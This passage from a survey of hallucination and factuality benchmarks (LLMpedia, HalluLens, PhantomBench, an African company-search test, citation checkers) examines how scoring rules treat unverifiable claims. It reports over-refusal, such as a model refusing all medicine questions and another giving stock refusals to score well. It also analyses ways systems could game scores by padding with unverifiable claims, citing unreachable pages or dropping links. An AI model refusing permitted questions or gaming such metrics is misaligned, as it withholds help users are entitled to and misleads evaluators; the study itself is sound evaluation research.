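- **Different models on the same subjects:** Saeed and Razniewski also had Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 write encyclopedias, and checked 1,000 subjects that all three models had covered. Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims but only 79.1% of Llama's. Since the pages were the same, Llama must have chosen details that Wikipedia was less likely to include, or made more mistakes.
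- **Writing from a fact sheet:** In a trial on 500 articles, GPT-5-mini first listed facts about the subject with its confidence in each. This reduced undecided claims from 6.0% to 3.4% and refuted ones from 4.5% to 3.6%.
- **Facts that a database records:** Braslavski and colleagues found that all three of their models made larger errors about the lengths of rare rivers than of popular ones.

The trial also casts doubt on the low refuted share. In the condition without the fact sheet, the settings were the same as in the main run, yet the judge refuted 4.5% of claims, almost four times the share in the random sample, and left far fewer undecided. Better evidence may have exposed more errors, though the two samples may also have differed in other ways.

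Wikipedia omits some true facts. The second *LLMpedia* paper describes an article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, four links from Bush. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims and left six undecided, and web pages supported five of those six. However, this example was chosen to demonstrate the paper's website, and an annual conference of researchers is much better documented online than most subjects that far from Bush.

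The length of the articles probably matters too. Giordano and Razniewski told models that little-known subjects might have only five or ten facts, and that they could return an empty list. With these instructions, GPT-5.4's support rate was 69% for the least documented subjects and 62% for the best documented, the reverse of the pattern in LLMpedia. DeepSeek V3.2 showed the opposite trend, with 37% for the least documented and 48% for the best documented. All the subjects had Wikipedia articles of at least 2,000 characters, so they were better documented than LLMpedia's most obscure subjects. Still, support need not fall with obscurity if a model makes fewer claims about subjects on which it has less information.

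Both explanations are probably partly right, but the figures can't show how much each contributes. The range of 56% to 99% covers only the 102 subjects at six links that have a Wikipedia page. If the claims about the other 98 subjects count as undecided, Wikipedia supports only about 29% of the total, and the share of true claims could be from 29% to more than 99%.

### Adding claims that no search can settle

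Suppose a model makes 100 claims about a subject, and the evidence supports 80, refutes 10 and leaves 10 undecided. When asked for a longer article, the model adds 50 invented details that no source mentions. The table compares this model with one that instead adds 50 true facts that no source mentions.

| Text | Supported | Refuted | Undecided | Refuted share | Precision among decided claims | Support rate | Actual error rate |
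|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 claims | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 89% | 80% | 10–20% |
| With 50 inventions | 80 | 10 | 60 | 7% | 89% | 53% | 40–47% |
| With 50 true but unrecorded facts | 80 | 10 | 60 | 7% | 89% | 53% | 7–13% |

Precision among decided claims doesn't change, because the additions are not counted in it. The refuted share falls, even in the second row, where the model has become much less accurate. The support rate is the only measure that worsens, but it worsens just as much when the additions are true. A model that padded its articles with inventions would therefore produce the pattern seen in LLMpedia, a low refuted share and stable precision.

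Something similar happened when Giordano and Razniewski varied how many facts they asked DeepSeek V3.2 for. When they asked for 5 to 10 facts about popular subjects and one about lesser-known ones, the evidence supported 55.6% of the facts, contradicted 11.3% and left 33.1% undecided. When they asked for 75 to 150 facts about popular subjects and 8 to 15 about the others, the supported share fell to 30.7%, the undecided share rose to 64.0% and the contradicted share fell to 5.3%. Precision among decided claims rose slightly, from 83% to 85%. A score based only on contradictions would suggest that the model became about twice as accurate when it wrote more.

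Nobody has established how many of the extra facts were false. Some undecided facts were probably true. For example, one model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, a locality of Kolkata, but the retrieved passages gave its location only as Kolkata. The researchers estimated that 20 web documents contain only 41% of the information in 200, so many true facts could have been missing from the evidence. GPT-5.4's support rate fell less over the same change, from 65.9% to 52.2%, and its contradicted share stayed nearly the same.

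### Rankings under the two rules

The three models in *LLMpedia* rank in the same order whether undecided claims are counted as errors or excluded, but the gaps between them change. The table shows results for the 1,000 shared subjects and for a separate sample of 1,000 articles from each model's own encyclopedia.

| Model | Shared subjects: precision | Shared subjects: support rate | Own subjects: precision | Own subjects: support rate |
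|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 98.5% | 88.6% | 97.8% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.1% | 85.8% | 95.5% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.2% | 79.1% | 94.1% | 64.5% |

When each model is scored on its own subjects, GPT-5-mini leads Llama by about 4 points in precision and 14 in support rate. A reader who saw only the precision scores could regard the models as almost interchangeable, although Llama is clearly worse by support rate.

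With more models, the order changes as well. The table compares four of the 20 models that Giordano and Razniewski tested.

| Model | Supported | Contradicted | Rank by support rate | Rank by precision among decided claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.8% | 7.2% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.2% | 2.0% | 6 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.5% | 18.2% | 13 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3% | 4.1% | 14 | 8 |

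Llama 4 Scout has a higher support rate than Gemini 3 Flash even though the evidence contradicted more than four times as many of its facts. Gemini listed many facts that the evidence did not settle. If none of them were true, Llama would be the more accurate model, but Gemini would be more accurate if more than about 27% of each model's undecided facts were true.

The benchmark's own ranking combines the support rate with recall, the share of facts in the evidence that the model mentioned. This puts Gemini third and Llama 19th. Gemini gets credit for covering more of the known facts, but the ranking doesn't show whether its undecided claims are true.

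GPT-5-mini, the source of LLMpedia's largest sample, had the lowest share of contradicted claims of all 20 models. Because its claims rarely contradict the evidence, the sample's figures may not apply to models such as Llama 4 Scout.

Saeed and Razniewski also compared LLMpedia with Grokipedia on 1,000 of the most-edited subjects in the English Wikipedia. GPT-5-mini wrote new articles on these subjects, and the judge checked up to ten claims from each article in both encyclopedias.

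| Evidence | Encyclopedia | Supported | Refuted | Undecided | Precision among decided claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | LLMpedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% | 98.6% |
| Wikipedia | Grokipedia | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% | 97.3% |
| Vetted web pages | LLMpedia | 76.3% | 0.7% | 23.0% | 98.8% |
| Vetted web pages | Grokipedia | 73.4% | 1.7% | 24.9% | 97.0% |

LLMpedia scores higher than Grokipedia under both rules and with both kinds of evidence. But with Wikipedia as evidence, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 86% to 99% for LLMpedia and from 79% to 98% for Grokipedia, so the undecided claims could reverse the result.

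Article length makes the comparison harder to interpret. The Grokipedia articles averaged 7,376 words, the Wikipedia articles 4,105, and the LLMpedia articles 2,016. A longer article can include more details that Wikipedia leaves out, so some of Grokipedia's extra undecided claims may be true. Its higher refuted share is better evidence of a real difference, because missing details alone wouldn't increase it.

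Obscurity increases the undecided share, but even on these famous, heavily edited subjects, 13.3% of LLMpedia's claims remained undecided when checked against Wikipedia.

### Subjects without a Wikipedia page

*WILDHALLUCINATIONS* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, had already drawn its subjects from outside Wikipedia. Its 7,917 subjects, including companies, software and podcasts, came from real conversations between users and chatbots. The researchers collected up to ten pages of evidence per subject from Google, and for 52% of subjects these included no Wikipedia page. They then asked 15 models to write a paragraph about each subject and scored the paragraphs with FActScore's method, so undecided claims counted as errors.

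Zhao and colleagues compared eight models on subjects with and without a Wikipedia page. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. All eight, including two that could search the web, wrote fewer paragraphs free of unsupported facts when the subject had no Wikipedia page. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate more about such subjects. Their score can't distinguish more hallucination from less available evidence, the explanation Saeed and Razniewski preferred for a similar fall two years later.

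Zhao and colleagues reviewed all the facts from three models about 50 subjects that their checker had rejected as unsupported, and attributed 19% to 27% of these rejections to errors by the checker. In some cases the search had missed the relevant passage, and in others the judge had misread it. In a separate review of models that search the web, the checker had rejected a claim that a Canon camera's touch screen has 4.2 million dots, although the page described it as a "4,200,000-dot touch screen".

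If 19% to 27% of LLMpedia's undecided claims at six links were true, about 64% to 68% of all its claims at six links would be true. This is another illustration, and the result may be too low because the rejected facts in the 2024 audit included contradicted ones, which are less likely to be true.

Refusals also affected the results. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest average support rate, 93.4%, but wrote about only 73% of the subjects. GPT-4o had a rate of 92.3% and wrote about 95% of them. On the 5,891 subjects that all five leading models wrote about, GPT-4o scored higher than Haiku, 95.1% to 93.7%. Declining the harder subjects had raised Haiku's average, although LLMpedia's prompts did not offer that option.

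Zhao and colleagues removed any subject for which they had no usable web page. *LLMpedia* leaves such subjects out of its rates. Both studies therefore omit many of the most obscure subjects, for which almost every claim would be undecided.

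## African company websites: when the cited page cannot be opened

Many search systems put a link beside each statement they generate. A checker can then use that page alone to judge whether the statement is supported, which is a narrower question than whether it is true. The check can fail because the page doesn't support the statement or because the page won't open. In the second case, the checker has no evidence either way.

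In *Attribute or Abstain*, Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed (2026) had to score both kinds of failure when they tested searches for African companies. Company registers in these markets are only partly online, and many company websites are out of date or block automated visitors.

### Searching for companies in six countries

The benchmark has 150 queries, 25 each for Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Senegal and Mozambique. In 84, the user wants a list, such as three cold-chain logistics companies in Kenya. In the other 66, the user asks about a named company, for example whether Safaricom is operating and where its head office is. Of these named companies, 42 are real and 24 are invented. For each field, such as city, sector or website, a system returns either nothing or a value with one link.

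Gibba and colleagues compared three systems, all using the same language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

- **BM25:** a keyword search over a fixed collection of pages that the other two systems had fetched or cited.
- **Web search:** a program that fetches the top five Google results and has the model answer from their text.
- **Konexium:** a commercial agent that plans its own searches, crawls websites and applies checks before it reports a fact. Gibba founded the company behind it.

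Another model, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, read a saved copy of each cited page and chose one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Effect on precision |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page supports the value | Counts for the system |
| Partial | The page supports part of it | Counts against |
| Unsupported | The page doesn't support it | Counts against |
| Wrong entity | The page or the claim is about a different company | Counts against |
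| Unreachable | The page doesn't open | Left out |

Precision here is the share of claims labelled "supported" among those whose page opened.

| System | Precision, averaged over queries | Precision, all claims together | Unreachable | Answerable fields answered with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 98% | 98% | 0% | 63% |
| Web search | 98% | 98% | 0% | 78% |
| Konexium | 68% | 39% | 2% | 0% |

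The last column covers only the queries about named companies. Konexium did no research on 45 of those 66 queries, and on 20 of the other 21 it reported companies other than those named. When asked about the fictitious Benue Crestline Agro Industries, it listed 17 real firms, nearly all in fields such as consulting and company registration. On queries that asked for a list, its precision was 84%.

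### Claims on pages that don't open

Gibba and colleagues leave unreachable claims out of the denominator and report their rate separately, so that a system is neither rewarded nor punished when a site blocks automated access. The rule made little difference here, since counting the unreachable claims as failures would lower Konexium's 39% to about 38%.

The two simpler systems have almost no unreachable claims because they open a page before they cite it. If a site blocks them, they lose a source and may leave the field empty, so blocking can reduce the number of questions they answer without affecting their precision. The unreachable rate also omits some blocked pages. Of the 1,405 claims in the sample, 36 cited pages whose site owners forbid automated fetching in a robots.txt file, and Gibba and colleagues did not have those claims judged.

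The reason a page fails to open affects how suspicious the claim is. For Konexium's list queries, 19 claims cited pages that would not open. The connection failed in 11 cases, and the server refused the request in 8. A refusal suggests that the site is running, and a person with a browser might be able to read the page. A "page not found" error is more worrying, because the system may have made up the address. Five claims by the simpler systems cited the same page, which returned this error, but the page had probably existed because these systems cite only pages they have fetched.

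As with other undecided claims, a page that cannot be opened is evidence against a claim only if unsupported claims cite such pages more often than supported claims do. This is likely when the address is invented, but not when the site blocks all automated visitors.

### Scoring an empty answer

An empty answer is correct only if no public page gives the information, so Gibba and colleagues had to find out which fields could be answered. They counted a field as answerable if their search agent or one of the tested systems had found a page with the value and they could verify the text on that page. Of the 252 fields about real companies, 198 were answerable and 32 were not. They excluded the other 22 because they could not tell which were answerable. All 144 fields about invented companies were unanswerable.

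An empty answer counts as a prediction that the field is unanswerable. Abstention precision is the share of empty answers for which that prediction is correct, and abstention recall is the share of unanswerable fields that the system left empty. The last row of the table shows what a program that left every field empty would score.

| System | Abstention precision | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
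| BM25 | 73% | 100% |
| Web search | 85% | 99% |
| Konexium | 52% | 89% |
| Always empty | 47% | 100% |

Most of Konexium's empty answers came from queries on which it did no research, so its recall of 89% is weak evidence of caution. On the 21 named-company queries it did research, its recall was 55%. It researched only five of the invented companies and reported real firms for all five.

The answerability labels also depend on which pages can be opened. If a company's city appears only on a page that blocks automated visitors, nobody could verify the text, so the field would end up unanswerable or unsettled. A system that gave the right city could then be marked down for not abstaining.

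### Three rules for the same ten claims

Other projects keep claims with unreachable sources in the denominator. Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026), in *Nomad*, describe a system that explores a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. To score a report, a model compares each claim with its sources, and the claim then receives a fixed number of points:

| Verdict | Points |
|---|---|
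| Supported | 1 |
| Partially supported | 0.5 |
| No citation | 0.3 |
| Source can't be retrieved | 0.25 |
| Not supported by the source | 0 |

Jia and colleagues give some credit for missing citations and unavailable sources because neither is a direct contradiction. But a claim gets 0 whether its source contradicts it or merely fails to support it, so a claim whose source opens but doesn't address it scores lower than one whose source can't be opened. FactBench's half weight for undecided claims is a similar compromise.

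A separate score for numbers ranks the cases differently. A number whose source can't be retrieved gets 0.1, while a number without a citation gets 0.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks, is the strictest of the three. It labels a claim "not supported" if its basis can't be found in the cited document, and "error" if the document can't be read because of a paywall, bot check or server fault. The main score divides supported claims by all claims that have a source to check, so an error lowers it as much as an unsupported claim does. Pages that can't be opened also lower a second score, the share of references that opened.

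Suppose a system makes ten claims about a company in Accra, each with a link to a different page. Six pages support their claims, two open but don't support their claims, and two don't open. The table shows the score under each rule, first for this set and then after two changes.

| Situation | Supported / unsupported / unopened | Gibba and colleagues | Nomad | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original claims | 6 / 2 / 2 | 75% | 65% | 60% |
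| The two unsupported claims now cite pages that don't open | 6 / 0 / 4 | 100% | 70% | 60% |
| Two of the supporting pages start blocking the checker | 4 / 2 / 4 | 67% | 50% | 40% |

Data from DEER show a similar gap. Two people checked 100 claims and found 82 supported and 5 not supported. The other 13 were presumably errors, the only remaining label. The support rate would then be 94% if the errors are excluded, 85% with Nomad's weight of 0.25, and 82% under DEER's own rule. If the unopened pages supported their claims about as often as the others did, excluding them gives nearly the right answer, and Nomad's weight is much too low.

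### What each rule rewards

If a score excludes unreachable pages, a system can cite them without lowering its precision. In the second row of the table, precision rises from 75% to 100% although the system has found no new evidence. The separate unreachable rate doubles from 20% to 40%, which would warn a careful reader but would not affect a ranking or training reward based on precision alone. The other measures Gibba and colleagues use limit the gain, because a claim that cites an unreachable page earns no credit for answering the field and, if the field is unanswerable, lowers abstention recall.

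DEER's rule removes this advantage but penalises a system for decisions made by website owners. In the third row, the system's score falls by 20 points although it has done nothing differently. The rule would penalise systems most when they research places or industries where many sites block automated visitors. Excluding unreachable pages isn't neutral here either, because the newly blocked pages supported their claims.

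A system can also raise its score under both Nomad's and DEER's rules by removing links. If the system in the example deleted its four failing links, its Nomad score would rise from 65% to 72%. DEER would first look for a source in earlier sentences. If it found none, it would drop the four claims from its main score, which would rise from 60% to 100%. A separate measure, the share of claims with a source to check, would fall to 60%. Nomad's own report writer leaves a claim without a citation if it finds no relevant source. Omitting the citation is better for readers than giving an irrelevant link, but it also earns 0.3 points instead of 0.

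None of the three papers measured whether systems shift towards citing unreachable pages or how much blocking lowers their scores. To test for the shift, researchers would have to train or tune a system on one of these scores. Measuring the effect of blocking would be easier, because they could save the cited pages, hide some from the checker and compare the scores.

Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, propose keeping every claim in the denominator so that a system can't improve its score by making evidence inaccessible. They would report this rate alongside the rate among claims that a reviewer could assess and the share of claims that could be assessed. For the original ten claims, these figures would be 60%, 75% and 80%. They also want missing measurements recorded with a reason instead of a zero or a default score. They have not yet run this evaluation, and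 both work for the organisation that develops the system it is meant to test.

Saving the text of each page when the system cites it would avoid much of the problem. Jia and colleagues use a saved copy if there is one and otherwise fetch the page. This could favour systems that keep their sources over those that return only links.

### How far the verdict depends on the judge

Even when every source is available, the choice of judge can change the score by more than the choice among these rules. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, an audit of Reddit Answers, the unsupported rate was 28.8% with MiniCheck as the judge and 11.0% with GPT-4o-mini. This 18-point gap is slightly larger than the 15 points between the strictest and most lenient rules for the original ten claims.

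Of the 2,000 claims, MiniCheck rejected about 400 that GPT-4o-mini did not, and GPT-4o-mini rejected about 46 that MiniCheck did not, so most of the disagreement came from MiniCheck being stricter. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.42 when they judged claims against comments quoted in the answer, but only 0.09 when they used similar comments that Reddit Answers had retrieved but not shown. Reddit Answers paraphrases and combines comments, which makes support harder to judge, and the audit doesn't establish which model was more accurate.

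DEER's automatic checker, GPT-5-mini, seems to be too strict. To save money, Han and colleagues gave it only the two most relevant passages from each page. It matched the human verdict on 77% of the 87 claims that people could judge. People had found 82 of those claims supported, so the model must have failed to confirm at least 15 supported claims.

Models agreed with each other much more often on the short company facts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same label as gpt-6.1-sol on 98% of 102 claims. But two people who labelled these claims together agreed with gpt-6.1-sol on only 76 of them. In 18 of the 26 disagreements, the claim was about a company other than the one in the query, and the people marked it "supported" because the page described that other company. Konexium's precision on this sample was therefore 97% by the human labels and 50% by gpt-6.1-sol's.

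The written guidelines supported the model's reading, and the human checkers made other mistakes. They quoted no evidence, and on test items with known answers, they marked a "page not found" error as supporting its claim. Gibba and colleagues report that the human check failed, so their labels are supported only by agreement between two models, which may share the same biases.

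## HalluLens: questions about things that do not exist

The African company benchmark included questions about 24 invented firms. A test that uses only such questions has no undecided claims. If a model confidently describes something that doesn't exist, it must have made the description up, so nobody needs to search for evidence on each detail.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, April 2025) is a benchmark from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. One of its new tasks has 9,950 questions about made-up species, medicines, businesses, events and products. Two other new tasks cover real subjects from Wikipedia.

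### Making the names

A program invents names for species and medicines by mixing words from real ones. A species has a two-part Latin name, so a mixture such as *Penapis lusitanica* looks real. The real names come from ITIS, a database with over 145,000 records of plants, animals and microbes, and from a list of 250,000 medicines. Bang and colleagues check that each invented name is not in the source its words came from. This gives 2,000 names each for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines.

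Language models invent the names of businesses, events and products. They are prompted for things that do not exist yet but sound familiar. Because models often recognise their own inventions as fictional, two models propose names and a third combines them, and the three models take turns in these roles. Bang and colleagues then look up each name with Brave Search and keep only the names it doesn't find.

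Both checks conclude that something does not exist when a search fails to find it. Let p be the probability that a new name belongs to something real, and c the fraction of such real things that the source covers. If the search produces no false matches, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a name is real after the search finds nothing as p(1 − c) / (1 − pc). Nobody has measured p or c for these names, so the values in the table are illustrative guesses.

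| Type of name | p | c | Real despite the failed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.09% |
| Medicine | 2% | 0.7 | 0.6% |
| Small business | 10% | 0.6 | 4% |

Biologists have named well over a million species, so ITIS would not include most real ones. The generated species names are still unlikely to belong to real species, because two words paired at random rarely form an existing name. The list of medicines is more complete, but manufacturers often sell one brand in several forms, so a real brand name joined to "cream" or "granules" could match a product missing from the list.

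Of the generated names, those of businesses are the most likely to belong to something real. One example is Storyhouse, supposedly a bookstore in Hong Kong. A real bookseller could easily choose that name, and a small shop may leave little trace online. Invented natural disasters are less likely to be real, since a real one would probably have been reported on the web. A few real businesses among the names would hardly affect the result for a model that accepts most of them, but they could matter for the most cautious model in the study, which accepted only 2.3% of the generated names.

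### What counts as a refusal

A model asked about a bookstore called Storyhouse fails if it describes a shop with a unique collection of novels, as in an example from the paper. It passes if it says it has no information about a bookstore by that name.

Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads each answer and decides whether it treats the subject as real. Its instructions include examples, some of which are close calls:

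| Subject | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Cheumatopsyche cingulatus* | It is a species of earthworm | Accepts the subject as real |
| Trixide-H Tablet | Offers general information and recommends asking a doctor | Accepts |
| Dalevo-M Granules | Seems to be a medication, but the name isn't widely recognised | Refuses |
| *Pseudopagurodes crinita* | Finds nothing on the species, but describes the genus as hermit crabs | Refuses |

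The score is the false acceptance rate:

false acceptance rate = answers that treat the subject as real / all questions

The judge agreed with people on 95% of 440 answers. An answer with one made-up sentence counts as much toward a model's score as an answer with a page of them. A Claude model treated the fictional plant *Koponeniella brandegeei* as real, describing it as a flowering plant native to Mexico, though it added that this was all it could confidently provide.

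### Results from 2025 and 2026

The table gives false acceptance rates from April 2025 for six of the 13 models tested, all of which date from 2024.

| Model | Medicines | Animals | Plants | Bacteria | Businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9% | 11% | 14% | 12% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 11% | 29% | 35% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 11% | 62% | 76% | 94% | 13% |
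| GPT-4o | 22% | 68% | 82% | 91% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 78% | 76% | 90% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 93% | 99% | 97% | 78% |

All 13 models accepted the recombined names more often than the generated ones, possibly because a Latin name containing a real genus gives the model details it can use, such as a family and a habitat, while a shop's name does not.

A larger test followed in June 2026. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those with no exact match in Dolma, a collection of web pages, books and papers with more than 2.3 trillion tokens. They acknowledge that Dolma may lack some real concepts, especially ones coined after 2023.

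HalluLens asked each model four kinds of question. The table shows how often models failed to abstain when asked about a sample of made-up events, places and creative works.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it refer to? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 3.9% | 57.7% | 38.0% | 67.5% |
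| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |

GPT-OSS seldom claimed that a made-up thing existed when asked directly, but two times in three it accepted a question about where the thing was. The wording of the question therefore has a large effect on the rate. All ten of the HalluLens wordings take the subject's existence for granted. (The GPT-OSS figures cover only the runs in which the model finished its answer.)

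Jung and Gonen also noticed that chatbots with web search often abstain on made-up concepts, probably because the search returns nothing. This is closed-world reasoning, and it works here because the subjects are absent from the web. They warn that the same reasoning could lead chatbots to abstain on real subjects in languages other than English, where searches may find less.

An answer can abstain and still contain invented claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining answers, all of which the score counts as successes. Of these, 23 made specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of those contained something false or non-existent.

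### Hallucination and factuality

Bang and colleagues distinguish hallucination from factual error. A factual error is an answer that is wrong about the world, while a hallucination is an answer that is inconsistent with the model's training data (extrinsic) or with the text the user supplied (intrinsic).

Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked where the latest Summer Olympics were held and answers Tokyo. After the 2024 Paris games, that answer is wrong, but it isn't a hallucination, because it matches what the model learned. If a user instead supplies a document that places the 2024 games in Cape Town and asks where they were held according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination, even though it is true, because it contradicts the document.

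The distinction makes little difference for a subject that does not exist, such as Storyhouse, because a description of it is both false and unsupported by the training data. For real subjects, the definition matters because it requires a checker to search the model's training data. Outsiders can seldom examine that data, so HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a substitute.

This matters most in LongWiki, the benchmark's long-answer task. LongWiki follows VeriScore's method but checks each claim against five Wikipedia passages instead of web results, and it counts undecided claims as hallucinations. If a model learned about the obscure engineer's medal from an obituary outside Wikipedia and mentioned it, LongWiki would score the claim as a hallucination, even though it would not be one under the benchmark's definition.

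To test this procedure, annotators checked 500 claims by hand. They found nothing in Wikipedia that settled 5% of the claims, and for another 15.4% they found evidence that the search had missed. Missed evidence therefore accounted for about three quarters of the claims that the passages left undecided. The judge still reached the right verdict on some of them, perhaps from memory, as with the claim that human hair is made of keratin. Its verdicts matched the annotators' on 76.8% of all the claims.

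### Fictional subjects and real ones

The false acceptance rate measures how often a model describes something fictional as if it were real, not how many details it invents about real but obscure subjects, which was the difficulty with LLMpedia. A model might identify every fictional name and still falsely claim that the real engineer won a medal.

In HalluLens, Llama 3.1 405B was much better than GPT-4o at rejecting fictional subjects, but more of its claims about real subjects were unsupported. Llama accepted an average of 7% of the fictional subjects, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. In LongWiki, Wikipedia supported 57% of Llama's claims and 71% of GPT-4o's. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, and the comparison is weak evidence about the rarest subjects because LongWiki leaves out the more obscure half of the Wikipedia pages.

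### Scoring well by refusing too much

A model that refused every question would have a perfect false acceptance rate of 0%. To detect this, HalluLens also includes 5,000 short questions with answers in Wikipedia and measures how often models refuse them. Bang and colleagues note that the two rates tend to move in opposite directions. The last column below is a model's refusal rate on fictional subjects minus its refusal rate on the Wikipedia questions.

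| Model | Accepts fictional subjects | Refuses real questions | Difference in refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 57% | 36 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 83% | 4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 30% | 16% | 54 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 37% | 57% | 6 points |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% | 54 points |
| Mistral Nemo | 83% | 1% | 15 points |

Llama 3.1 8B had the second-lowest false acceptance rate of the 13 models, and GPT-4o had the tenth-lowest. But Llama refused questions about real things almost as often as questions about fictional ones, while GPT-4o distinguished between them far better. The difference between a model's two refusal rates is only a rough measure of this ability, because the real questions ask for one specific fact and the fictional ones ask for a general description. Refusing a real question can also be sensible. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 48% of the real questions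 it answered, so answering more of them would probably have produced many more errors.

The Wikipedia questions can also miss over-refusal that is limited to one topic. Gemma 2 27B refused only 19% of them, but it refuses to discuss medicines at all, whether or not they exist, so its rate for medicines is 0%. This lowers its average on recombined names to 61%, which puts it ahead of GPT-4o at 66%. Without medicines, GPT-4o is slightly ahead, with 80.6% against Gemma's 81.3%.

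The same thing happened in *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026), a study of diffusion language models, which produce a whole text at once and refine it in steps. Guo and Tan reran the HalluLens tasks with a different judge. Dream-7B-Instruct accepted 48% of the fictional species and medicines, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a conventional model from the same family of weights, accepted 80%. But Dream often gave a stock refusal. Asked about the fictional "atrich-l liquid", it answered that it could not provide information on specific medications. Guo and Tan call its success essentially a false positive. On the Wikipedia questions, Dream refused less often than Qwen (11% against 19%), so the cause of its lower acceptance rate was clear only from reading the answers. A better control would ask about real medicines in the same words.

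A model can have a low rate of invention without over-refusing. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) pairs coding requests that no program can satisfy with solvable ones. Models wrote ungrounded code for 54% of the impossible requests, and the best model, MiniMax-M3, did so for 23%. Only one of the 1,547 responses to the solvable requests was a wrongful refusal.

PhantomBench has the closest control for obscure subjects. Jung and Gonen asked eight models about made-up concepts, rare real concepts with at most 15 matches in Dolma, and common ones with at least 500. The three small models that abstained most on made-up concepts (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on common ones. Some of the abstentions on common concepts were reasonable, since a question such as "Where was it discovered?" doesn't suit every concept.

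Across combinations of model, question and type of concept, abstention on made-up concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare ones (0.755) and weakly with abstention on common ones (0.322). Jung and Gonen conclude that researchers can use made-up concepts in place of rare ones to study how models behave. The correlation supports this for abstention rates, but it doesn't show whether models' answers about rare concepts are true. An accurate description of a rare disease and one with half the symptoms made up would both count as not abstaining.

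## Checking whether a cited work exists

HalluLens and PhantomBench use subjects that were known in advance to be made up, but when a language model cites a paper, somebody has to find out whether the paper is real. In an existence check, a program searches bibliographic databases for the cited work and compares any records it finds with the reference.

An empty search is stronger evidence against a cited work's existence than against most claims, because publishers register what they publish. Crossref, a registry of DOIs (permanent identifiers for documents), has records of over 140 million works. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from scientific papers in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of them at the first attempt. Coverage (c) is therefore high, but the probability of refuting a false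 reference (d) is usually low, because no database lists nonexistent papers.

Coverage depends on the kind of work. A recent article in a large journal almost certainly has a record, while a company's technical report from 1962 may have none.

### From the reference list to a verdict

The program first extracts the reference list and splits each entry into authors, title, year, venue and DOI. Mistakes at this stage can make real works impossible to find. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) corrected an earlier study of 50 survey papers by reading the references from the papers' source files instead of from PDFs. The earlier study had classed 939 references as phantoms, but none of them turned out to be fabricated. One fault was that its rule for recognising DOIs also captured the text after them.

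Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran into similar problems. Their first search left 4.9% of references unmatched. Removing entries that were not academic works reduced this to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again reduced it to 1.54%.

If a reference has a DOI, the program looks it up and checks that the record describes the same work. It also searches for the title in several databases, because many references have no DOI and a DOI can be wrong. It matches titles approximately to allow for typing errors and differences in punctuation. The program then compares the authors, year and venue, and gives a verdict.

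Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes a free web tool that works mainly from titles and authors:

1. Ask Crossref for the three closest records, or ask Semantic Scholar if Crossref returns nothing.
2. Score each record from 0 to 100 for similarity to the reference, and keep the best.
3. If the best score is below 70, or any detail looks wrong, search Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex too.
4. Compare the authors in the three databases. Add 10 points if all three agree on at least two authors, and flag any author whom they do not all list.
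5. Report that the work exists if the score is above 50.

The tool converts titles to lower case, removes everything except letters and digits, and counts the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other:

title similarity = 1 − changes / length of the longer title

Author similarity is the share of the record's family names that appear in the reference. If the title is more than 80% similar but the authors are less than 90% similar, the confidence score is

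title similarity − ½ × (100 − author similarity)

with both similarities as percentages. If all the fields match well, the score is the average for title, authors, journal and year, plus any bonus. The tool deducts 10 to 20 points for most other problems, such as a name that matches no author on record.

Step 4 could produce many false alarms. If one of the three databases lacks a paper, no author appears in all three lists, so following the published procedure literally would flag every author as possibly fabricated.

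### Three references

The table applies these steps to three references. The first cites Stephens's real paper *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, and the other two are illustrations.

| Reference | DOI lookup | Title search | Appropriate verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephens's paper, with "Baysian" in the title | No DOI given | 98% similar, same author | Real, with a typing error |
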